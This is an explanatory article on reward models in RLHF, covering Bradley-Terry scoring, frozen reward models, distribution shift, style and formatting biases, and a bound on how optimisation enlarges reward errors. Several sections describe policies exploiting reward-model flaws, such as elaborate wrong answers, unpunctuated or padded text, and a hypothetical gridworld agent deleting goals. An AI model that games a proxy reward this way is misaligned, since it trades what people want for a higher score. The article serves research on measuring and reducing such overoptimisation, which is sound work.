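# Reward models outside their training distribution, and fitting a generator to a frozen reward model

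## Reward models, generators and what freezing means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which stands in for human judgement of the response or for its correctness. Developers of large language models use these scores because people cannot grade everything a model writes during training. They collect judgements on a limited set of prompts and responses, called the training distribution, fit a reward model to those judgements, and use it to score text that nobody has read. The model that writes the text is called the generator. The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, gather preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language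 model against the reward model's scores.

A reward model's scores are trustworthy, at best, for text that resembles what people judged. But generators change as they train, and developers often keep a reward model long after they have replaced the generator whose outputs they used to build it. They can then either pay for new judgements and update the reward model, or leave it unchanged and adjust the generator, its prompts or its sampling until the old scores are a usable guide again.

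### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where an annotator has marked the better one. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for preferring comparisons to grades: annotators only have to rank the responses, the worse response serves as a baseline, and a ranking of N responses yields N(N−1)/2 pairs. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt.

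To turn comparisons into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which every item has a hidden strength. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any score difference to a probability between 0 and 1, with equal scores giving one half. If the annotator chose y₁, the loss for the pair is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), and training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

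Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and a half-trained reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model's estimated probability that a person prefers A is 69%. If the annotator did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator preferred B, the loss would be −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and the correction to the weights would be larger. If later training widens the gap in A's favour to 1.5, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss for an annotator who chose A falls to 0.20.

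Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. Comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and should not read the raw score as an absolute utility.

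The free constant does no harm when scores are compared within a single prompt, but it can do a lot of harm when they are compared across prompts. Lambert gives a table of five prompts with four scored responses each. Selecting the best response per prompt keeps one from every row. Selecting the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, where the best score is only 0.6. Adding 0.5 to every score in the fifth row would give that prompt at least three of the five places, even though the score differences within every preference pair would stay the same.

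The Bradley-Terry model also makes stronger assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only score differences matter, and pairs are independent of one another and of who annotated them. People often violate these assumptions. If two annotators weigh brevity and detail differently, the reward model learns an average of their preferences, which Chaudhari and colleagues point out may match neither.

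Reward models differ in what they output. A scalar reward model is a language model with a small linear layer in place of its word-prediction layer, so one pass over the text produces one number. A generative reward model writes an assessment and then a verdict, and its score comes from the probability of the verdict word. *RLBFF* (2025) takes the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" after the model has reasoned through the task. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the whole, and uses labels for individual steps. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) lists people, other models and simulated continuations as sources of these labels. An outcome reward model learns from labels that mark whole answers correct or incorrect.

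### Two uses of the scores

Developers can train the generator on the scores. Reinforcement learning calls a generator in training the policy, written π, and the copy saved before optimisation began is the reference model, π_ref. The standard objective is to maximise, for each prompt,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over responses y that the policy produces. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, so it is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy favours text that the reference model would hardly ever write. The positive number β sets the price of moving.

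This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Written out in full, the quantity to maximise is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing each term of that sum by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence from π to that distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

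π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of the response's score divided by β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model answers the question about the sky with A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. At β = 1, the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 raise A's share to about 36%. At β = 0.1, they raise it to 99.9%. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score. The sum Z(x) covers every possible text, so nobody computes it for a real language model. Training algorithms instead approach the optimum by sampling responses and making small changes to the weights.

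*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the same formula for r. The result is β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus β log Z(x), and the second term cancels in a Bradley-Terry comparison because it is constant for each prompt. Developers can therefore fit a generator directly to preference pairs without a separate reward model, so there is none to freeze.

The other use leaves the generator's weights alone. In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With the same two answers, a single sample produces A one time in five. Best-of-4 returns it 59% of the time, since one A among the four samples is enough, and best-of-16 returns it 97% of the time. (Lambert distinguishes this from rejection sampling, which goes on to fine-tune the generator on the winners.)

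Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, whereas the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective also depends, through the exponential, on the size of the gaps between their scores. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only preserve the correct ranking, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would serve. This is right for best-of-n, because the top response stays on top, but less so for the KL-regularised objective. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, but a transformation that stretches some gaps and compresses others changes the optimal policy in a way that adjusting β generally cannot undo.

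Both uses push outputs towards whatever the reward model scores highly, and its scores are only a proxy for what people want. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track the goal. To detect overoptimisation, experimenters need a measure of true quality. They often use a gold reward, which is a stronger reward model or an answer key that they stipulate to be correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made this the usual design by replacing human annotators with a fixed gold reward model.

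### Freezing, and the reasons for it

A frozen reward model is one whose weights stay fixed while the generator trains or samples against it. Freezing in this limited sense is normal in RLHF. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the reward model as frozen throughout the scoring stage, with no gradients flowing into it, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats both the reward model and the reference model as fixed in its objective. The length of the freeze varies. Chaudhari and colleagues describe feedback collection as a continual process, with several rounds to improve the model, so a developer with the budget can update the reward model between runs. The harder case is a reward model that stays fixed across many runs, or while its owner replaces one generator with another.

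The most obvious reason to keep a reward model fixed is the cost of collecting more human feedback. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, large language models need thousands to millions of feedback points, from evaluators who must be recruited and trained to agree with one another. Scoring with a finished reward model takes few resources by comparison. A scalar reward model needs one forward pass per response, while the generator needs one for every token it writes.

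Freezing r also keeps the optimal policy fixed throughout a run. If r changes partway through, the optimal policy can change too, and the free constant makes scores from before and after hard to compare, since a jump in the average may reflect only a new offset. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, note that developers use reward models for data selection and for moderation at the time of use as well as for RLHF. Every update would require them to recheck each of these uses. Finally, some teams have no choice but to freeze the reward model. A team that downloads a published one doesn't get access to its annotators and may have no way to obtain more labels of the same kind.

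### Prompt shift, response shift and task shift

The drawback of freezing a reward model is that it does not learn from inputs it receives later. These inputs can differ from its training data in more than one way.

Prompt shift means new questions. A reward model whose annotators compared answers to everyday chat requests may have to score answers about contract law.

Response shift means new kinds of answer, possibly to old questions. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to search for weak points in well-known reward models and found that the models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. Probably no annotator had compared many such answers. Optimisation causes response shift even when the prompts stay the same, because training changes what the generator writes.

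Task shift is a change in what counts as a good output. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a pair of input and output texts that deserves one reward if the task was to summarise the input and another if the task was to expand it. They add that the problem disappears when the prompt states the task, because the inputs then differ. The change of task becomes a change of prompt, though a reward model trained only on summaries still has little basis for judging other tasks.

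Chaudhari and colleagues quantify prompt and response shift with two ratios. Context coverage is the share of all possible prompts on which people gave feedback, and output coverage is the share of possible responses to those prompts that people judged. Both are tiny. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ responses of just ten tokens, so no annotation budget could cover a meaningful share of them, and many different scoring functions fit the judged examples perfectly while disagreeing elsewhere. The ratios are also of limited practical use, since they are close to zero for good and bad reward models alike. A more useful notion of coverage is how well the reward model's training data represent the outputs that the generator now produces. This can be high for one generator and low for another, even with the same reward model. The loss of accuracy from each shift has to be measured.

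### Three things that go by the name of calibration

Probability calibration means making scores match the probability that a response is correct, so that about 80% of responses scored 0.8 are correct. Bradley-Terry training does not do this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that the absolute value of a Bradley-Terry reward has no probabilistic meaning. The difference between two scores gives only the probability that a person prefers one response to the other, and both may be wrong. Outcome reward models come closer because they are trained on responses labeled correct or incorrect and output a probability, but that probability is not guaranteed to stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

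Rank calibration replaces a raw score with its percentile among the reference model's own responses to the same prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the "calibrated reward" as the chance that a response outscores a random response from the reference model, with ties counting one half. If a response beats 70 of 100 reference samples and ties with 10, its calibrated reward is 0.75. Rank calibration removes the free constant, because adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ranks. But the calibrated reward doesn't measure correctness. If the reference model always gets a question wrong, the highest-scoring wrong answer still receives a value near 1, whereas a probability-calibrated score should be near 0.

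"Calibration" can also refer to changes in the generator. Sequence Likelihood Calibration, for example, adjusts the probabilities that the generator assigns to whole responses. Lambert identifies it as the first modern method for training a generator on preferences without a separate reward model. "Adapting the generator" is a clearer name for the broader practice of changing its prompts, weights or sampling to suit a fixed reward model. This practice changes which texts the reward model has to score, but not the score it gives to any particular text.

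## How reward models score unfamiliar prompts, responses and tasks

Where annotators made no comparisons, a reward model's scores depend on which features of the text it came to rely on during training.

### Why the training data leave scores undetermined

Suppose a reward model scores a response as a·c + b·l, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, l is the length in hundreds of words, and training sets the weights a and b. In every training pair, the annotator prefers a correct response to a wrong one that is 200 words shorter. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score difference, which is a + 2b for every pair. A model that rewards only correctness (a = 2, b = 0) and one that rewards only length (a = 0, b = 1) both produce a difference of 2, so both assign 88% probability to the annotator's choice and have the same loss.

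The difference becomes a − 2b for a new pair in which the correct answer is 200 words shorter. The first model still gives the correct answer a probability of 88%, while the second gives it 12%.

Training can easily end nearer the second model. If both weights start at zero, a small increase in b lowers the loss twice as fast as the same increase in a, because the paired responses differ by two units of length and only one of correctness. Gradient descent therefore keeps b at twice a. On the new pair, the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's is a − 4a, or −3a, so the model scores the wrong answer higher. More training pairs of the same kind would not help, but pairs with a shorter correct answer would. Real reward models start from a pretrained language model and have far more features, but the same ambiguity arises.

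A spurious feature tracks quality in the training data without causing it. Length is the best-known example. An apology could be another. Annotators who reject dangerous answers mostly choose refusals, and refusals often open with an apology, so a reward model may give apologetic answers high scores even when the request was harmless. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics. A person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The rules "pack the paintbrush" and "pack art supplies" fit the demonstration equally well, and they lead to different actions only when there is modelling clay on the table.

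Reward models can also rely on formatting. RewardBench is a widely used test set that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that the correct solution to each of its mathematics problems happens to give the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one always gives it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, but it could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

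### A worked case in a gridworld

It is hard to find out what rule a large reward model has learned, so Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used an environment small enough to make this possible. An agent moves around an 11 × 11 greyscale image towards a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a neural network to predict this reward from the frames before and after each move, using the true values as labels so that human error could not affect the results.

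The true rule depends on both frames. The earlier one shows where the goal is, and the later one shows whether the agent now covers it. But when the researchers computed how strongly the output responded to each pixel, nearly all the sensitivity was in the later frame. They guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible in the later frame and 1 otherwise. This shortcut is always right when the board has a single goal, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

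Tests on handmade scenes confirmed the guess. With the goal removed, the network output a value near 1, though the true reward was 0. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it output about 0, though the true reward was 1. With many goals, its output was well below zero.

These errors did little damage when Michaud and colleagues trained policies in a version of the environment with two permanent goals. The learned reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do, and the policies earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the correct function. The researchers also described, but did not test, a scene with an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it. Under the learned reward, the agent would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero.

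The case shows why wrong scores and wrong behaviour need to be measured separately. A reward model's scores can shift a great deal on unfamiliar inputs while the best response still gets the highest score. Most of the experiments below therefore measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated prompt shift from response shift. They tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the small language model DeBERTa, on human comparisons of English summaries. To create unfamiliar text, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

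They also measured calibration, in a slightly different sense from the probability calibration defined earlier. A reward model's confidence on a pair is the Bradley-Terry probability that it assigns to the response it prefers. Expected calibration error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of pairs with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A low value means the model agrees with annotators about as often as its confidence implies.

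| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompt lowered accuracy by two points, and translating the responses lowered it by six to seven. Translating only the prompt also reduced calibration error, presumably because confidence dropped slightly more than accuracy did.

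To vary unfamiliarity more finely, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with rising probability. When responses were slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With heavy garbling, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on clean text. This doesn't make the scores useful, because a model that is 50% confident and right half the time is well calibrated but useless. The researchers also doubted whether the original human preferences still applied to such text. The translated responses behaved like lightly garbled ones with about 15% of words disturbed, a level at which the model is overconfident.

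The insensitivity to prompts may be a defect rather than robustness. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected. In this dataset the prompt is the text to be summarised, and nobody can check whether a summary is correct without it. A reward model that does nearly as well without that text must be relying largely on how the summary reads.

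LeVine and colleagues tested a warning signal for unfamiliar inputs, which would help anyone who keeps a reward model frozen. The signal, −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), needs only the model's scores for the two responses being compared, and is higher when both scores are low. It ranked a random unfamiliar example above a random familiar one 63% of the time for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% when both were translated, compared with 50% for guessing. Better results would have been surprising, because adding a constant to both scores changes the signal, and preference data don't determine that constant.

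The experiment provides encouraging but narrow evidence of transfer between languages. The researchers suggest that multilingual pretraining had already taught the model to represent French, Spanish and German text similarly to its English equivalent. Translation errors may account for part of the loss. All three languages are close relatives of English with plenty of text online, so the result gives little reason to expect similar transfer to a language that is rare in the pretraining data.

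### Style against substance

A response that reads well but has one wrong word is harder for a reward model to score than a translated one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct explanation, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

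Earlier test sets often paired a better response from a strong language model with a worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both responses in most of their 1,327 pairs, and used an uncensored model for harmful answers. They produced every response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones over 400. Comparing each style of the correct response with each style of the wrong one gives nine accuracies. "Normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs in which the correct response is more elaborate, and "hard" accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong response is more elaborate.

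The best of nearly 40 reward models in 2024, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, had an easy accuracy of 89.0%, a normal accuracy of 74.7% and a hard accuracy of 46.6%. (The abstract calls 46.6% an average, but the model's average was 70.1%.) Guessing would give 50%. Its hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it scored a more elaborate wrong answer above a plainer right one about seven times in ten, and a policy trained on these scores could learn formatting before it learned to answer correctly.

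The style effect can also favour shorter responses. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, leaned towards the plainer response, with a hard accuracy of 69.4% and an easy accuracy of only 57.5%. Substance sometimes mattered more than style. In the safety category, where the correct response might refuse a dangerous request and the wrong one comply, the Skywork model averaged 95.7% accuracy.

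These scores are for reward models from 2024, but a 2025 test found a similar weakness in ten top-ranked models on RewardBench. Wu and colleagues applied 28 rewrites that should leave the ranking of two responses unchanged. Some follow a template, such as placing ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrase and speech recognition errors. A third group is specific to particular subjects. For example, one rewrite adds the comment "bad" after each line of the correct program and "good" after each line of the wrong one. Most rewrites alter both responses in the same way, so a fair penalty for ugly text would lower both scores equally. Accuracy still fell for both small and large models, in many cases below 50%. The three generative reward models in the test were also brittle.

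Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by penalising a reward model during training for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. On chat prompts, the rewrites lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 93.6% to 78.3%, and the regularised model's from 90.5% to 82.6%. The penalty also helped with rewrites other than paraphrases. But the regularised model was less accurate before the rewrites in all four categories, and on safety prompts it was also less accurate after them, at 73.1% against 75.3%.

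It is less clear how well such tests predict the quality of a trained policy. Liu and colleagues compared reward models trained on four preference datasets with the policies trained on them. Policy performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench accuracy and 0.21 with RewardBench accuracy. Even the RM-Bench correlation, with a p-value of 0.07, was not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

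### Transfer from one task to another

Reward models can generalize surprisingly well to distant subjects. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of training and test sets from different distributions. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained only to judge answers to Python programming instructions correctly judged 84% of response pairs about US history. One trained on easy visual pattern puzzles was 75% accurate on much harder ones.

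Raw accuracy on a new task can mislead, because the underlying language model might be bad at the subject or might have been good at it before any training. Clymer and colleagues correct for both with two ratios. Let S be the accuracy on the new task after training on the old one, T the accuracy after training on the new task itself, and Z the accuracy of choosing the response that is more predictable under the language model. S/T is the share of attainable accuracy that transferred, and (S − Z)/T is the share that training on the old task added. If S were 72%, T 90% and Z 63%, the ratios would be 80% and 10%.

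The correction for predictable text mattered because the reward models typically gave higher scores to predictable responses. The researchers conclude that this partly explains the strong transfer, since good answers about Python and history both resemble ordinary well-written text. The test design may also have contributed to the strong transfer. For transfers between distant subjects, the researchers instructed ChatGPT to write the bad responses, and its habits in doing so could be recognisable in any subject.

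Clymer and colleagues then wrote examples in which following the instruction and sounding like a typical person lead to different answers. One simplified prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed when a prompt offered money or a free personal trainer for a wrong answer. Their training data had never separated following the instruction from writing what a person on the internet would write, so the second rule also fit the data well enough.

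The researchers collected the 15 most difficult shifts into a benchmark called GENIES. Methods that work on the model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15. These results, from language models of 2023, suggest that how much two subjects differ is a poor guide to whether a reward model will transfer between them. A reward model trained on programming can work on history if the same surface features mark good answers in both, but it can fail on a simple question about dogs if those features don't mark good answers there.

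### Explicit and implicit reward models

A generator trained by direct preference optimisation can serve as a reward model. Its implicit score, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. A developer could freeze this score and use it on other generators' outputs, but it may score unfamiliar text differently from an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs.

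Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On familiar data neither had an advantage, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data the explicit model was ahead in over 90%, though by only 3 points on average and 7 at most. The implicit model also did worse when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the responses, by using a different generator.

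Small differences in the reward models' accuracy had a larger effect in training. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of preference optimisation on a 2-billion-parameter generator, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to select the preferred responses. The generator's win rate against GPT-4, corrected for length, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

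Liu and colleagues found the opposite on RM-Bench, where implicit reward models beat explicit ones trained on the same data by 2.0 to 5.3 points for each of four preference datasets. The base models differed, which may fully explain the result. The choice of tests could also explain it. Lin and colleagues used ordinary preference datasets, and if longer and better formatted answers tend to win in all of them, as they may, a model that relies on style will transfer well between them. RM-Bench removes that advantage. Neither group tested this explanation, and the evidence does not justify preferring either kind of model in general.

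Liu and colleagues showed that an implicit reward model needs its reference model. Without it, accuracy fell to between 3.3 and 9.5 points below that of the explicit models. The score is then just the probability of the response, so longer responses score lower and predictable wording scores higher. Anyone who freezes an implicit reward model therefore has to keep the reference model's weights too.

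### Reasoning and tools before the verdict

Since 2025, many reward models write out an analysis before they choose a response, and some can search for evidence. In principle this should help with unfamiliar inputs, because a model that checks a claim can rely less on surface features. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *OpenReward*, using long answers about Wikipedia topics, scientific research and medicine. They had a language model answer each question twice, once with a source document and once without, and labelled the answer written with the document as better.

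Reasoning alone helped little on these questions. Three 7-billion-parameter reward models that reason before judging averaged 49.9%, 54.2% and 54.3%, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which outputs a score without reasoning, averaged 49.5%. All four scores are close to chance. Access to search tools raised GPT-4o from 54.1% to 62.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 58.3% to 63.2%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 improved by less than two points.

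Training on the right kind of data made a larger difference. When Hu and colleagues trained one of the reasoning models further on 27,000 pairs built in the same way as the test, its accuracy without tools rose from 54.2% to 68.0%. Their own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same pairs to use tools, reached 91.3%. Because that model had trained on data like the test, its score doesn't measure transfer. Some of the low scores also raise doubts about the labels. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 without tools agreed with the label only 33% of the time, well below chance. Either the model favored fluent answers without sources, or the answer written from a document was not always the better one.

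The fairer comparison uses two test sets that were new to the tool-using model, RewardBench and PandaLM. It averaged 78.5% on them, against 78.1% for a reasoning model trained on 420,000 examples and between 70.5% and 73.4% for three others. This suggests that the tool-using model uses training data efficiently, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because all the models can reason and they differ in training data and method. A proper test would train two reward models on the same pairs, one with a written analysis and one without, and test both on unfamiliar tasks. Given these results and the brittleness of generative reward models under rewriting, there is no good reason to assume that reasoning closes the gap.

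### Training a reward model to transfer better

Much of a reward model's ability to judge new text comes from its pretraining, and preference training can damage it. The new scoring layer starts with random weights, and the first corrections pass through it into the rest of the network. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, reduce the damage by keeping the original word-prediction layer next to the scoring layer. Both read the same hidden states, the internal vectors that the network computes from the text. The training loss is

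(1 − α) L_reward + α L_text,

where L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, L_text is a text-generation loss and α sets the balance. In the simplest and most reliable version, L_text rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred response. The hidden states must then remain good enough to write text as well as to score it.

Yang and colleagues motivate the idea theoretically, starting with a reward model that must both fit the preference data and withstand the policy that exploits it most under a KL penalty. That policy has the exponential form given earlier for the KL-regularised objective. Under certain assumptions, substituting it into the problem leaves the reward loss plus text-generation losses. The practical method loosens the exact link between policy and reward by giving each its own output layer.

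With 400,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, regularisation raised accuracy on familiar data only from 72.1% to 73.2%. It raised accuracy from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 71.2% to 73.4% on MT-Bench. The gains were larger with 40,000 pairs, where HHH-Alignment accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.7%. Averaging three separate reward models also helped, and with the larger dataset it slightly beat the regularised model on MT-Bench, but it requires training three models. Freezing the pretrained network and fitting only a new scoring layer gave the worst results with the larger dataset, so the network needs some adaptation to preferences.

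The regularised models also chose better responses when selecting from many. In best-of-n with up to 405 responses per prompt, the regularised 7-billion-parameter model's choices reached an average gold reward of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model's.

More data and larger models help too. Training on ten times as many pairs raised the RewardBench average of an ordinary reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral from 68.2% to 76.3%. With regularisation, training on the smaller dataset gave 78.3%. At 400,000 pairs, the ordinary Mistral model scored 8 points higher than the ordinary 2-billion-parameter one, though the two come from different model families. But larger models can still have style bias. On RM-Bench, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model averaged 69.5%, slightly below the 8-billion-parameter leader, although its hard accuracy was higher than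 the leader's, at 56.1%.

The choice of preference data can matter as much as either. The explicit reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on different datasets had RM-Bench averages ranging from 52.2% with Chatbot Arena comparisons to 60.1% with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, trains a reward model on several distributions using two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on one distribution with the current reward model, and the outer loop adjusts the reward model so that the resulting policy agrees better with human preferences on that distribution. Jia reports better results than a range of baselines on 22 held-out distributions covering sentiment and question answering.

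Later refinements have brought smaller gains. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that scores every prefix of a response during training and pushes neighbouring prefixes towards similar scores, most strongly where a generator finds the next token likely. Adding this to hidden-state regularisation raised the RewardBench average from 73.0% to 75.8% with 40,000 pairs. But the 73.0% came from Zhou and colleagues' reproduction of hidden-state regularisation, for which Yang and colleagues had reported 69.5%. The 3.5-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than the 2.8-point improvement, so differences of two or three points between published reward models deserve little weight.

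All these methods apply before the reward model is frozen. After that, its inputs can still be changed, as Amin and colleagues do in robotics. A language model infers the purpose behind the demonstrations and matches each new object to a training object with the same role. For example, modelling clay is treated as a paintbrush when the purpose is to pack art supplies. The fixed reward function then scores the scene with the training objects substituted for the new ones. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, this worked better than matching by appearance or name.

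## How optimisation enlarges reward errors

A reward model's rare mistakes barely affect its average accuracy on a fixed test set. They can matter far more once a developer optimises against the scores, because optimisation favours high-scoring responses, whether they are good or just overrated. An error that affects one response in a hundred during testing can affect half of the optimised output.

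### A bound based on coverage

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives an upper bound on how much the errors can grow. Let r* be the true reward of a response and r the reward model's score, both between 0 and 1, and let e = r − r* be the error. The training distribution D_train pairs the prompts that annotators saw with responses from the generator or mixture of generators that supplied the comparisons. The new distribution D_new pairs the prompts now in use with the optimised generator's responses.

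The derivation compares two objectives for the same generator, one using r and the other r*. Both subtract the same KL penalty, which cancels, so the gap between them is the average error on the new outputs, E_new[e]. To relate this to the training distribution, let w be the ratio D_new/D_train. A kind of response that has become 50 times as common has w = 50. Then

E_new[e] = E_train[w·e].

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

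|E_train[w·e]| ≤ √E_train[w²] × √E_train[e²].

The second factor is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution. The first depends on the chi-squared divergence, χ² = E_train[(w − 1)²], which measures how far D_new has moved from D_train. Multiplying out the square gives E_train[w²] − 2E_train[w] + 1. Since the new probabilities sum to one, E_train[w] = 1, and so E_train[w²] = 1 + χ². The result is

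|gap| ≤ C × (root-mean-square training error), where C = √(1 + χ²).

C equals 1 when the two distributions coincide and grows as coverage gets worse.

Suppose 99% of training responses have a true reward of 0.6 and a score of 0.6, while the remaining 1% have a true reward of 0.3 and a score of 0.8. The root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05. On the training distribution, the average score is 0.602 and the average true reward is 0.597, so the reward model looks accurate. Suppose optimisation then produces a generator that gives overscored responses half the time. The weight w is 50 for overscored responses and about 0.505 for the rest, so E_train[w²] is 0.01 × 2,500 + 0.99 × 0.255, or about 25.25. C is its square root, about 5.025, and the bound is about 0.251. The actual gap is 0.25, because the average score has risen to 0.70 while the average true reward has fallen to 0.45.

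The bound is almost exact here because the generator moved towards the responses that the reward model overrates. If it had instead moved by the same amount towards a different 1% of responses, all scored correctly, C and the bound would be the same, but the true gap would be only about 0.0025. The bound describes the worst case for a given amount of movement. Optimisation tends towards that case because it favours high scores, and overrating raises scores.

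The bound assumes that every pair the new generator can produce has some probability under D_train, and that the chi-squared divergence and the mean squared training error are both finite. Language models usually satisfy the first assumption because they give almost every text at least a tiny probability, but C can still be very large. A generator that makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely makes the whole response about 21,000 times as likely.

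The training error is also hard to measure. Tang and colleagues note that pairwise labels do not usually reveal this error, because it depends on the true reward. The free constant in Bradley-Terry scores also affects e and therefore the bound. The bound is more useful for explaining what drives the error than for certifying a particular generator.

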